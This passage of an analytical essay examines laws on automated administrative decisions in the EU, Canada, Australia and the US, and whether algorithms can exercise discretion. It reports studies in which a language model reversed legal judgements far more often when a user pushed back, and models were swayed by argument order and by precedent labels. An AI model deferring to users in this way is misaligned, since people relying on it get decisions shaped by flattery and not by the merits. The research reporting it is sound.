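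The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding about the loan. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the bank that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would deny having decided anything.

*SCHUFA* changes the legal position of people who decide only in name. The Dutch grants official of the early 1980s, who pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed, would have satisfied § 35a because a person formally took part. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, however, the computer's proposal may already have been the decision. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so applying it within a single office is an inference. But it would be strange if a bank could avoid Article 22 by calculating the score itself.

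Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report a criticism of the ruling that seems to me hard to answer—though perhaps not fatal.

 

Whether a person took part in a decision is a fairly objective question, but how heavily that person relied on a score is hard to prove. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, its loan officers may be following the score blindly, or they may have read each file and reached the same conclusion because the score is a good predictor. The refusal rate is consistent with both explanations, and applicants don't usually have access to it.

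In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision instead, which would help businesses that automate routine contracts. Because the proposal would keep the word "solely", the problem of measuring how much people rely on the algorithm would remain.

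### Canada ties the human to the harm

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a government policy, not a statute, but it binds federal departments. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. These range from Level I, where the likely effects on people's rights, health or economic interests are minor, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious and permanent. Departments may let a Level I or II system decide individual cases without human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

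If the directive covered Vancouver's dog rules, it might allow a computer to decide whether an owner must put up a warning sign. That decision is purely discretionary, but its effect on the owner is small and easily reversed. A welfare debt of several thousand dollars would probably need a human decision, even if it followed from a formula. McCann's test would lead to roughly the opposite results.

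The contrast is partial, because departments also report in the questionnaire whether the system replaces human judgement or discretion, and a yes raises the score. A low score doesn't make an automated decision lawful, since the ordinary rules against fettering discretion still apply. But discretion is one of many factors in the rating, and each department assesses its own system.

### Australia's disability insurance Act

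Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It spends over A$50 billion a year, and its agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's guide to the amending bill. No staff could read that many claims, so some automation is unavoidable.

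The bill of May 2026 went well beyond processing claims by letting the agency's chief executive arrange for computer programs to make "evaluative determinations". These cover exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a requirement has been met. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) called this the most radical part of the automation provisions in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney. Australian statutes already contained 46 provisions that let computers make decisions, but the three writers knew of none that expressly extended to discretion.

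Parliament kept the power, but in July the House of Representatives added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). More than 4,500 people and organisations took part in a Senate committee's inquiry, and the committee's only recommendation was that the bill proceed. People with Disability Australia condemned the recommendation in *PWDA slams Senate Committee’s Recommendation to Pass NDIS Bill*.

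The Senate made further changes on 18 August. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no changes to the automation provisions, but it does list new safeguards for debts, which look like a lesson from Robodebt. The agency must tell participants that a debt exists and why, and give them 28 days to respond. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force.

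#### What a program may decide

The Act first requires that the provision under which the program acts be on a list. Parliament listed four provisions, which deal with the contents of older support plans, the payment of claims, the making of claims and maximum prices. The minister can add others by an instrument that Parliament can strike down. If an added provision involves evaluative determinations, the minister must be satisfied that automating it is appropriate.

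Second, the chief executive must personally authorise the arrangement in writing. Third, if the program will make evaluative determinations, the chief executive must issue a "standard operating procedure instrument" that lists circumstances in which the determination must always go a particular way. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a program to detect, and the result must be consistent with how the chief executive could decide.

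The Parliament of Australia memorandum uses letters to illustrate which decisions a program can make. If A, B, C or D is present, the answer is always yes, and if E, F, G or H is present, it is always no. A person decides any case that fits none of these. In a more practical example, a program approves a claim for equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the participant's plan.

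The government argues that people still decide "truly discretionary" questions. This argument is stronger than it sounds, because Australian statutes use the language of judgement for some simple matters, and much of what the Act treats as evaluative only requires applying rules. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive "is satisfied" that the right person made it, on the right form and in time. Being satisfied is legally a state of mind, but a program can check whether a claim arrived within 90 days by comparing two dates.

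The difficulty is the word "always". Such a commitment would normally fetter discretion, but here Parliament has authorised it. The instrument is still troubling because it sends a case to a person only when the case fits none of the listed circumstances. A case that fits one but also has an unusual feature therefore stays with the program.

For instance, a participant might submit a claim on day 95 because she was in hospital. If the instrument listed "more than 90 days old" as a ground for refusal, the program would refuse her claim regardless of her hospital stay. A careful chief executive would see that late claims shouldn't always fail and would send them all to staff. But that protection depends on someone anticipating cases like hers, which Hart thought rule-makers can't reliably do.

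Brennan and colleagues objected to the bill as introduced. They wanted Parliament itself to protect human discretion, and pointed out that Parliament can strike down the minister's instrument but not an operating procedure. They found nothing in the bill that required oversight by ordinary staff, and warned that the minister's power to add provisions could in theory lead to the entire scheme being automated.

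The government replies to that last point that it listed only provisions it had fully worked out how to automate. It is considering age and residency checks next, and it deliberately left out the sections on new support plans. This is reassuring about its present intentions, but the power is as wide as the critics describe.

Brennan and colleagues would generally forbid automated discretion but allow it where it clearly benefits the person affected. They noticed that every example in the original memorandum involved rejecting claims. The revised version adds the example of approving equipment, which is much easier to defend, but it still includes programs that reject claims for being late, incomplete or over budget. The Finnish agencies that automate only approvals would leave those rejections to officials.

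#### What a person can review

The Act treats a program's actions as the chief executive's own. A participant who could have asked for a review of a human decision can ask for the same review of an automated one, first inside the agency and then at a tribunal. The Act doesn't create a right of review where none existed before. In those cases, the participant can only complain and hope that the chief executive substitutes a better decision. A substituted decision can take effect from the date of the original.

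Only the chief executive may use this power of substitution. The government presents this as a guarantee that responsibility stays at the most senior level. Brennan and colleagues saw it as a bottleneck, because the staff who know the participants can't use the power to correct an obvious mistake, and nothing obliges the chief executive to consider a request. With 660,000 claims a day, a hypothetical error rate of one in ten thousand would produce 66 mistakes daily, which is probably more than one person's office could handle.

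They also feared that the Act would block internal review, because the chief executive may not review his or her own decision. The Parliament of Australia memorandum points to a subsection that lifts this bar for decisions made by a program, which appears to resolve the legal concern. But an internal review will be worth little if the reviewer only rereads the same operating procedure.

Where the law already requires notice of a decision, the notice must mention that a computer program made it. But the decision remains valid even if the agency forgets to mention this, or if the chief executive fails in the duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that programs operate lawfully. The government wanted certainty for the thousands of payments made each day, and it notes that courts can still review the decisions. Even so, German law gives a person stronger grounds to challenge a decision,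 because breaching § 35a makes the decision itself unlawful.

#### The budget that nobody may change

The most important decision for a participant is how much support the scheme will fund, and the automation provisions may affect it less than the rest of the reform does. Under plans announced in 2025, an assessor interviews the participant using a tool called I-CAN, and the results produce a budget. Brennan and colleagues describe a model in which staff could no longer amend that budget and could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs.

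A spokesperson for the agency said that I-CAN was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would conduct the interviews. Brennan and colleagues replied that it fit the definition exactly, since human involvement counts only if the person has real power over the outcome. (They made a similar complaint about Australia's tool for assessing aged care.) They also understood that the tribunal would be able to order another assessment but not change the plan.

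Under the 2026 Act, the scheme's rules set out how to calculate a person's budget from their assessment. If those rules fix the amount, no discretion remains for a computer to take over. A law protecting discretion from automation would then have no effect, even though a planner used to ask what the person needed and nobody with the power to act on the answer does so now.

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, has been more cautious. Its guidance stresses the risks of automating evaluative decisions and recommends that agencies take legal advice first. The government consulted on a general framework for automated decisions in late 2024 but had published no recommendations by the end of May 2026. A safeguards bill followed in September, after the NDIS Act had passed.

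### A clinician must refuse

American health insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment, and they may refuse if they decide it isn't medically necessary. Deciding this takes evaluative judgement, and a wrong refusal can harm the patient's health. Several states now reserve that judgement for clinicians.

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. A 2025 Texas law forbids using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. In Arizona, a medical director must personally review each refusal on medical grounds and exercise independent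 judgement.

These laws combine the two kinds of line, since they apply only to judgements that no rule settles, and only when the decision would go against the patient. Software may still approve a scan, or reject a claim because the policy has lapsed, which is a question of fact. The insurer loses the speed of automation only when it refuses care on such a judgement, which also reduces the temptation to refuse cheaply and in bulk.

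However, many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and federal law largely exempts their plans from state insurance rules. Two people with the same illness may therefore have different rights because their employers finance health cover differently.

### Discretion or impact?

A ban on automating discretionary decisions prevents a formula from settling matters that the legislature wanted a person to consider. It does not protect people harmed by rules, so it would not have helped Robodebt's victims, whose entitlements were set by rules. An agency that finds discretion inconvenient can also avoid the ban by asking for rules that remove the discretion, as the Australian budget method shows. The ban is sometimes too strict, since it requires officials to make choices as minor as those about a warning sign.

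Legislatures can remove discretion from a decision by redrafting the law, but it is harder to remove the decision's impact that way. A person who loses her income is in the same trouble whether she lost it through a formula or a judgement. But Canada rates the impact of whole systems, not individual cases, and a twenty-dollar change that hardly matters to most people may leave one of them unable to buy medicine. Small discretionary decisions can also each fall below the impact threshold, even though a person who depends on public services may face dozens of them a year.

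A deeper problem with requiring a human wherever the stakes are high is that the human has nothing to decide if a rule fixes the outcome. An official at the end of the Robodebt process could have confirmed the arithmetic and still sent out a false debt.

Whether a person makes a decision should depend on whether it needs discretion, at least if McCann is right about what algorithms cannot do. The evidence, checking and opportunity to appeal required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, whether a person or an algorithm decides. Of the laws compared here, the American insurance statutes come closest to using both tests, partly because they deal with one narrow kind of decision.

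## Can an algorithm exercise discretion?

For McCann, people have to stay in discretionary decisions because an algorithm is never a site of discretion. He doesn't argue that programs decide badly. He allows that a program might produce the same spread of decisions as human officials, and he would still object, because it wouldn't have reasoned its way there as a person does. Better test scores therefore can't refute him on their own. His argument runs roughly like this:

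1. Where the law grants a discretion, someone has a duty to exercise it.
2. Exercising it means reasoning about the case at hand with an open mind, and being able to revise one's criteria along the way.
3. An algorithm's outputs vary only within boundaries fixed beforehand, or at random.
4. Deciding within boundaries fixed beforehand is fettering, and deciding at random is arbitrary.
5. So an algorithm is not a site of discretion, and the people around it must exercise whatever discretion the law calls for.

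The article came out in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT was released, and its examples are tax formulas, lotteries and trained scoring tools. It now matters a great deal whether the claim about fixed boundaries holds for language models, which read whatever an applicant writes and respond with reasons.

### The duties attached to discretion

McCann draws five duties from Canadian case law and treats a breach of any of them as a failure to exercise discretion. A program could meet more of these duties than one might expect.

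An official must stay within the power that the statute grants. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Vavilov* (2019), its leading case on how courts review officials' decisions, that nobody can justify a decision that goes beyond the statute's wording. Programs should be good at staying within such limits. If Vancouver let a program choose only from the eleven licence conditions in its by-law, the program could not impose any others. A language model writing freely might invent a condition, but a simple check would catch it.

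An official must not decide arbitrarily, which rules out bad faith, whims and irrelevant purposes. McCann concedes that an algorithm can't act in bad faith, but adds that this doesn't mean it acts in good faith. That is true, but an owner fighting the "aggressive" label will usually care more about whether something irrelevant, such as her postcode, affected the result, and people can check that by testing the program.

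An official must not create a reasonable apprehension of bias. Courts ask whether an informed person who had thought the matter through would expect the decision-maker to be unfair. Much of the case law concerns tribunals whose members discuss cases with colleagues who never heard the parties. Tribunals may hold these discussions to keep decisions consistent, but they may not make them compulsory or take attendance. The discussion must keep to law and policy, and the members who heard the case must decide it. A program has no personal ties to applicants, but if a department trained it on ten years of the department's own refusals, an informed person might well expect it to refuse.

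An official must also keep an open mind, which the Supreme Court has tested by asking whether any submissions would be futile. A program made of hand-written rules fails this test because nothing the owner writes in the comments box can change the outcome.

The last duty is not to fetter the discretion. An official can depart from a guideline in an unusual case, but a program made of hand-written rules can't depart from them. Both duties that cause trouble for programs therefore require that a new fact or a good argument be able to change the outcome.

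### Which fruit stall to inspect

The premise that someone has a duty to exercise discretion is solid where an official decides about a person. McCann derives the duty from that person's right to have the discretion exercised. But some discretionary choices hardly affect anyone in the way a decision about a particular person does.

Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, imagines a local health authority that oversees fruit vendors. If an inspector finds rotten fruit, the authority may close the shop, impose a fine or publicise the matter in the newspaper. But the authority can't visit every vendor, so someone must first choose whom to inspect, and the law leaves that choice open too. Covilla would let a model trained on past inspections make this choice alone. The choice depends on correlations, and picking one shop over another doesn't affect the owner's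 rights. A statistical pattern is also hardly a worse reason to pick a shop than an inspector's memory of walking past it, which might be her only reason.

He would not let the model choose the penalty. More generally, he excludes full automation where the result could harm someone's rights, where the choice is about policy (such as what a public body should buy and how much it should spend), and where the official has to work out causes in a particular context. A person should also decide any appeal.

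Covilla has two replies to the objection that an algorithm fetters an official's discretion. First, if the responsible official has authorised the algorithm, it resembles an internal directive, which an authority may lawfully give itself in some cases. Second, a machine-learning model updates with new data, much as an inspector learns from experience.

Comparing an algorithm to a directive works for inspections but not for decisions about individuals, at least in Canada, where a directive is lawful only if officials can depart from it. The argument that algorithms can be updated is weaker still, because retraining happens later, when someone decides to do it, and does not help the person whose case is unusual today.

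Even inspections aren't quite harmless. A model trained on past visits will tend to send inspectors back to the shops they already watched, and a shop they visit every month has more chances of being fined. Covilla's exception still seems right, because an office that has to decide where to send its inspectors doesn't owe any particular vendor a hearing about that decision, so McCann's argument barely applies.

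### What "beforehand" means

The premise about fixed boundaries is plainly true of hand-written rules and nearly as true of an ordinary scoring model, which takes a fixed set of inputs. If the form has no field for a hospital stay, a hospital stay can't affect the score.

A language model is not limited to a fixed list of factors. If a disability scheme participant files her claim on day 95 instead of day 90 because she was in hospital, a model that reads her covering letter can give the hospital stay weight, even though nobody told it to look for one. Its answer may vary from run to run because the software picks among likely words at random. An operator can turn most of that randomness off, but the answer may still change when someone adds or removes the letter.

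The language model's numerical settings don't change while it is in use, so its response to every possible letter was already fixed when training ended. But nobody at the company that trained it decided anything about late claims. The law on fettering is about a different kind of fixing, where someone closes off a question before hearing the person concerned, as the scheme's chief executive does by deciding that late claims always fail.

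McCann also requires that a decision-maker be able to refine the criteria. A language model can do something like this within a single case. If an owner argues that chasing a jogger who has picked up the dog's ball isn't "hostile", the model may apply that distinction to the other incidents in the file. The distinction won't carry over to next week's cases unless someone stores it, whereas an animal control officer will probably remember it. But an officer who listens carefully and finds no reason to change her criteria has surely exercised discretion, so the requirement can only be that she *could* have changed them.

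### Would the argument condemn a brain?

The claim that a program must be either fettered or arbitrary resembles an old puzzle about free will, in which a choice seems unfree whether earlier causes determine it or chance produces it. Suppose an officer's brain follows physical causes, perhaps with a little noise. Her decision about a dog then results from the state of her brain that morning, what the owner and neighbour told her, and the noise. By McCann's reasoning, she would be fettered or arbitrary, and so would every other official.

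An official's discretion is fettered when she is closed to considerations that the statute makes relevant. No court treats it as fettered merely because something caused her decision. If the officer would have decided differently had the owner produced a witness, her discretion isn't fettered, however her neurons work. By the same test, neither is that of a program that would respond to such considerations.

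McCann also defends his position by citing work in cognitive science which holds that human thought depends on having a body, with perception and emotion. That may well be how people think, but it doesn't follow that nothing else could attend properly to a case, and he reports the view more than he argues for it.

McCann's conclusion has a better defence in the philosophy of responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people can be responsible for what they do even if everything has a cause, provided that the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is the person's *own*, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. A language model might meet the condition about reasons, but it is much harder to say what would count as ownership for a program that can't be sued, dismissed or ashamed. The ownership condition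 could therefore support McCann's conclusion, as a claim about human commitment, even though his dilemma fails.

### A kind of task or a kind of thinking?

In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (2019), the public administration scholars Matthew Young, Justin Bullock and Jesse Lecy treat discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions. Any program that does such a task therefore exercises "artificial discretion", and the remaining question is how it compares with human discretion. They expect it to be cheaper, easier to scale up and sometimes better in quality, but they have serious concerns about equity, whether managers can control it and whether the public will accept it.

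Managers can use this definition to make comparisons, but it assumes an answer to McCann's question. If an agency chose grant recipients by random draw instead of assessing the applicants, it would still have carried out a task that calls for nontrivial decisions. Yet almost nobody would say that the draw had exercised discretion, even badly. The definition omits Hart's second sense of discretion, choosing with a certain wisdom or deliberation.

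Matching human results isn't enough to show that an algorithm exercises discretion. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that language models' criminal sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. But a program could score well on that measure by giving every burglar the average sentence for burglary.

McCann's definition has the opposite problem. It counts only human reasoning as discretion, so nothing a program did could be evidence of discretion. The conclusion that algorithms cannot exercise discretion therefore follows from the definition alone.

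Courts take a middle position for practical reasons. They can't observe how an official reached a decision, so they check whether the written reasons are coherent and fit the facts and the law. An official who tossed a coin and then wrote an excellent letter would pass. Catching her would require giving her the same case again with one fact changed, but she would remember the first version. Researchers can run this test on a program thousands of times. A program that responds to reasons should change its answer when a relevant fact changes, keep it when an irrelevant one does, and consider the parties' arguments without simply siding with whoever spoke last.

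### Sympathetic facts

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that an earlier experiment had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent regardless of whether the defendant was sympathetic, as law students' decisions had in the same case. The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant but not by precedent.

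*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Anthropic's model Claude drafted and the two lawyers edited, describes their attempts to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts, but then always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Claude's draft suggested that such strictness could be valuable where emotion might cloud judgment, but Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

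According to the University of Chicago Law School's article *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the pattern had held in later experiments. Judges deciding which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute were inconsistent and occasionally made mistakes, while the models followed the governing rules every time. However, the experiment counted any departure from the law as an error. Where the law was an open standard, a judge who departed from the expected answer may have been using the discretion the standard gave her.

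Decision-makers sometimes have a duty to ignore sympathy. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested eight models on such cases. In one, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage, but the lender requires 680. Some prompts added a vivid story about insecure housing and personal danger, and others added an equally long but irrelevant passage, such as one about a botanical garden. Across nine scenarios and more than 14,000 answers, the hardship stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Studies of people in comparable situations have found substantial effects.

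Chun and Elkins also changed the decisive fact, for example by raising the credit score to 700. The models then gave the correct new answer 82 per cent of the time. In four financial and medical scenarios the figure was at least 97 per cent, but in two appeals over university grades it was only 44 and 55 per cent. Those appeals depended on whether a student's documentation was good enough, the closest the experiment came to testing evaluative judgement. In a follow-up on immigration, Chun and Elkins deliberately left out rules with wide scope for waivers, because a hardship story could legitimately affect those decisions. Their results are encouraging for rule-bound decisions but provide little evidence about discretionary ones.

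Other models have responded strongly to the person they were judging. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors with a range of ideologies in controversial criminal cases, and collected 432,000 decisions. An emotional statement by the defendant could backfire, because the simulated jurors might treat it as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. The ideology assigned to a juror also strongly affected the severity of the verdict.

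Wu's results don't contradict *Judge AI*, because a juror isn't an appeal judge. But they make it doubtful that language models are formalists by nature. Someone writing a model's instructions for a benefits office could probably make its decisions strict or lenient, and would then be exercising discretion over every later case, perhaps without noticing.

### Arguments and their order

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested something very close to the duty to keep an open mind. A good judge must be open to persuasion, but shouldn't simply side with the better advocate. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so no answer was uncontroversially right. Four language models of differing skill wrote arguments for each side. Then 20 models or model set-ups,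 mostly from 2025, acted as judge, each reading one argument for each side, with the two arguments written by different models.

Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments should favour each advocate half the time. They measured a judge's persuadability as the distance between an advocate's win rate and one half, |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins in *n* trials. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the judge's persuadability is 0.25. Every judge was persuadable to some degree. The stronger advocate won 58 to 70 per cent of trials on average, depending on the judge, and the strongest beat the weakest in 63 to 90 per cent.

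So submissions to a language model can affect its decision, unlike comments typed into the rule program's box. It is less clear whether the models responded to the law or to the prose, though legal substance mattered somewhat. When Suttle and Lillis gave an AI advocate the arguments from the real case, it beat a copy of itself without them in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin.

They then swapped the order in which the two sides appeared. The winner changed in 11 per cent of trials for the steadiest judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58 per cent for GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. This order is clearly an irrelevant consideration. GPT-5 nano had also seemed to be one of the least persuadable judges, apparently because it failed to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

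Suttle and Lillis also tested whether the models were simply complying with the user. They asked each model to decide without any arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11 per cent of cases when the argument came in a fresh prompt, and in 55 per cent when the same argument came as a user's reply to its first answer. The legal content was identical, so most of those reversals look like deference to the user. An office that let applicants argue with such a model in a chat window would reward those who push back.

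### Past decisions

Officials may consult earlier decisions, and consistency is a good reason to do so, but they fetter their discretion if they treat those decisions as binding. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much weight language models give to past cases when they are supposed to decide by the written policy.

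In one example, a customer wants a refund for a co-operative video game, bought nine days ago and played for three hours, because an update has removed the co-operative mode. The policy guarantees refunds only under two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretionary review. Yao and colleagues also gave the model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, three similar but weaker past requests, including one from a customer who had owned the game for 200 days and played it for 120 hours. When all three were marked as denied, the model approved the new request in none of six tries. When they changed only these marks to "approve", it approved the request in all six.

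They repeated this with 65 requests under nine paraphrased public policies, all close calls that the model had approved in some of four earlier tries and denied in others. The past cases were near-copies of each request, altered so that the facts supported either approval or denial. Without any past cases, the model approved 55.1 per cent of the time. With them, its approval rates were as follows:

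| Recorded decision on the past cases | Past facts supported approval | Past facts supported denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions moved approval by about 42 points on average, and by about 33 points in GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. This may not be fettering. If an office really has refunded a game after 120 hours of play, a fair-minded official might think three hours deserves a refund too. The effect also shrank to 9 points when the past cases resembled some other request under the same policy, so the model wasn't copying blindly. But another of the three past requests in the video game example was for a kind of in-game currency the policy never refunds. A careful official who saw it marked as approved might ask whether the record was wrong.

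The effect of the facts is harder to defend. Past cases with good facts made the model less likely to approve the new request, perhaps because the request looked weak by comparison. Even when the earlier customers had deserved approval and received it, the model approved only 44 per cent of new requests, compared with 55 per cent when it saw no past cases. Yao and colleagues found that good facts lowered the approval rate by about 25 points for requests that human annotators would have approved and 23 points for those they would have denied, so the model was not just correcting itself towards the right answer. An applicant could lose a discretionary refund because the database happened to return three people with better claims.

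### What a better model would not settle

Some of the argument against algorithms is out of date. Programs can now consider facts their designers didn't list, and what an applicant writes can change the result. Inconsistency also depends partly on a model's ability. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two models each rank homeless households by vulnerability twice, using the same data. The correlation between a model's two rankings was never above 0.48, and for one group it was 0.03, which is almost no agreement. Both models were small and old even at the time, and larger ones would probably be more consistent. Sensitivity to the order of arguments varies fivefold between models, so it may shrink too. In Yao and colleagues' experiment on invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced the influence of recorded decisions from 55 points to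 about 38.

A model with none of these faults would still face other objections. In Canada, an official generally needs authority from a statute to delegate a discretion, however capable the delegate is, and this applies to human colleagues as well.

McCann's objection that algorithms eliminate alternative readings of the law would also still stand. In *Tremblay* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada accepted that tribunal members who face a new question may contradict one another for a while before a consensus emerges, and found no sign that the legislature wanted to cut that process short. If a single model decides every case in a province, its first reading of "provocation" becomes the rule, and no other officer is trying a different one. A more capable model could make this worse, since people would have less reason to question its reading. An agency could run several models that disagree,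 but somebody would have to choose how much disagreement to allow and when to end it.

Finally, responding to reasons can't settle a choice when the reasons are evenly balanced. Yao and colleagues' close calls were requests that the model approved on some tries and denied on others, and an official might be just as torn between requiring a muzzle and requiring a short leash. In the University of Chicago Law School's account, Posner says of such cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Literally flipping a coin would breach the duty not to decide arbitrarily, whoever flipped it. Since by assumption a human has no better reasoning to offer in these cases, Posner wants one there as someone to argue with.

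## What is lost when no person deliberates over the case?

If an algorithm decided every case exactly as a good official would, nobody would get a worse outcome. Anything lost would have to lie in how the decisions were made or who made them.

An American sentencing case suggests that the way a decision is made can wrong someone even if it doesn't change the outcome. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him had a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender is likely to commit further crimes. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret and warned against using it for sentencing.

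In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) find it plausible that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the report. Racial discrimination doesn't explain how he was wronged either, because he is white and the program appears to disadvantage black defendants. Rubel et al. think the court failed to respect him as a person because he couldn't find out how the program had evaluated him and use that knowledge to argue his case.

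That seems right, but a program with a published method could have given Loomis the explanation he lacked. So anyone who thinks a person must decide needs a further argument. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several, some much stronger than others.

### Someone who stands behind the decision

McCann puts most weight on human commitment, meaning that the decision-maker accepts the decision as her own, along with its effects on the person concerned. He takes the idea from Robert Cover, a Yale law professor who wrote in the 1980s about the violence in legal interpretation. A judge's interpretation of a statute, unlike a critic's reading of a poem, can send someone to prison or take away their child. Cover thought that people create legal meaning only by committing themselves to those consequences.

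An algorithm can remove this commitment from both the people who design it and the front-line staff who use it. The designers decide what the law means without meeting the people affected, and the staff who do meet them can say that the computer decided. A family may then have to leave the country even though no individual concluded that they should. Rubel and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this, "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect action by attributing it to an algorithm.

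Bureaucracies, however, try to keep personal commitment out. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) cites the sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant, who carries out an order exactly as if he agreed with it. In return, he bears little or no blame if he stays within the rules. Citizens have reason to like this arrangement, since an official's own convictions might be unpleasant.

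McCann could answer that Weber was describing officials who follow orders, whereas an animal control officer choosing between a muzzle and a short leash has no order to follow. This answer works, but it limits the need for commitment to cases where the law leaves a choice. It also doesn't settle who must be committed. A senior official who has studied a system, read a sample of its decisions and signed for them has committed herself to something, but she hasn't accepted any one result knowing whose life it affects.

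### Officials who differ

Cover also called it "jurispathic" when courts choose one reading of the law and discard the others, because doing so kills legal meaning that a community has created. McCann borrows the word to object that algorithms eliminate alternative readings. A supreme court does this deliberately too, and people who need to know what the law requires are often grateful. But unlike an algorithm, the court must give reasons for rejecting a reading after hearing an argument for it.

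The political theorist Bernardo Zacka spent months as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency, and described how staff drift towards one of several narrow attitudes. Some become indifferent and simply process people, some devote themselves to the clients they feel for, and others become enforcers who look for cheats. Each attitude goes wrong if nothing balances it. An enforcer may spot a forged payslip that a more caring colleague would accept, while that colleague may realise that a man who has missed three appointments can't read the letters. Zacka therefore wants officials, as a group, to keep a diverse enough range of attitudes.

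Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that an AI system in a public agency is often more like a front-line official than a neutral instrument, and often like an indifferent official. If an agency replaces staff who have different attitudes with such a system, it gets the same attitude in every case. Comparing outcomes might not reveal the loss at first, because the system could match a good official on all of this year's cases and still leave the agency with nobody to see a new problem differently next year.

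Schmitz and Bryson share the worry but don't accept the comparison, because no fixed number of AI systems replaces a given number of officials. They also suspect that calling the systems "indifferent" is optimistic, because a system may be biased towards the interests of the company that provides it.

To an applicant, though, variety among officials looks like chance. A mother may keep or lose her benefit depending on whether the enforcer or the caring official handles her case, and the mixture helps her only if those two check each other's work. An agency could also build variety into software. Wu gave simulated jurors a range of ideologies, and an agency could similarly run each file through a strict program and a lenient one, with a person deciding whenever the results differ.

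Zacka's argument is therefore against uniformity, and it applies equally to an office that hires only enforcers. Software does have a disadvantage that is hard to remove, because managers who can set a program's disposition can also eliminate any disposition they find awkward, whereas they never fully control the attitudes of their staff.

### Taking part in the decision

McCann draws on the Canadian administrative lawyer Geneviève Cartier for what he calls deliberative ideals, the expectations that a decision-maker will listen, give reasons and be willing to change her mind. For Cartier, official decisions are justified through collaboration between courts, officials and citizens. On this view, an officer who hears a dog's owner is both collecting facts and working out with the owner what the city can reasonably demand. The officer should also ask herself whether the city ought to intervene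 at all.

A language model can now do the visible parts of deliberation. It gives reasons, and Suttle and Lillis found that arguments can change its answer. It can also give each person more time. A woman who can explain her circumstances to a chatbot for an hour, late at night and in her first language, may well take a fuller part in the decision than one who gets ten minutes with an official.

The chatbot doesn't pass on the complaints it receives. An officer who has heard five owners make the same complaint may raise it with her colleagues, and eventually the council may hear about it. A judge who has to impose a harsh penalty on one defendant after another is likely to wonder whether the penalty is right. An agency could recover some of this by searching its transcripts for rules that keep causing hardship, perhaps more thoroughly than staff gossip did, but somebody would still have to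 read the results and care about them.

### Bearing the weight

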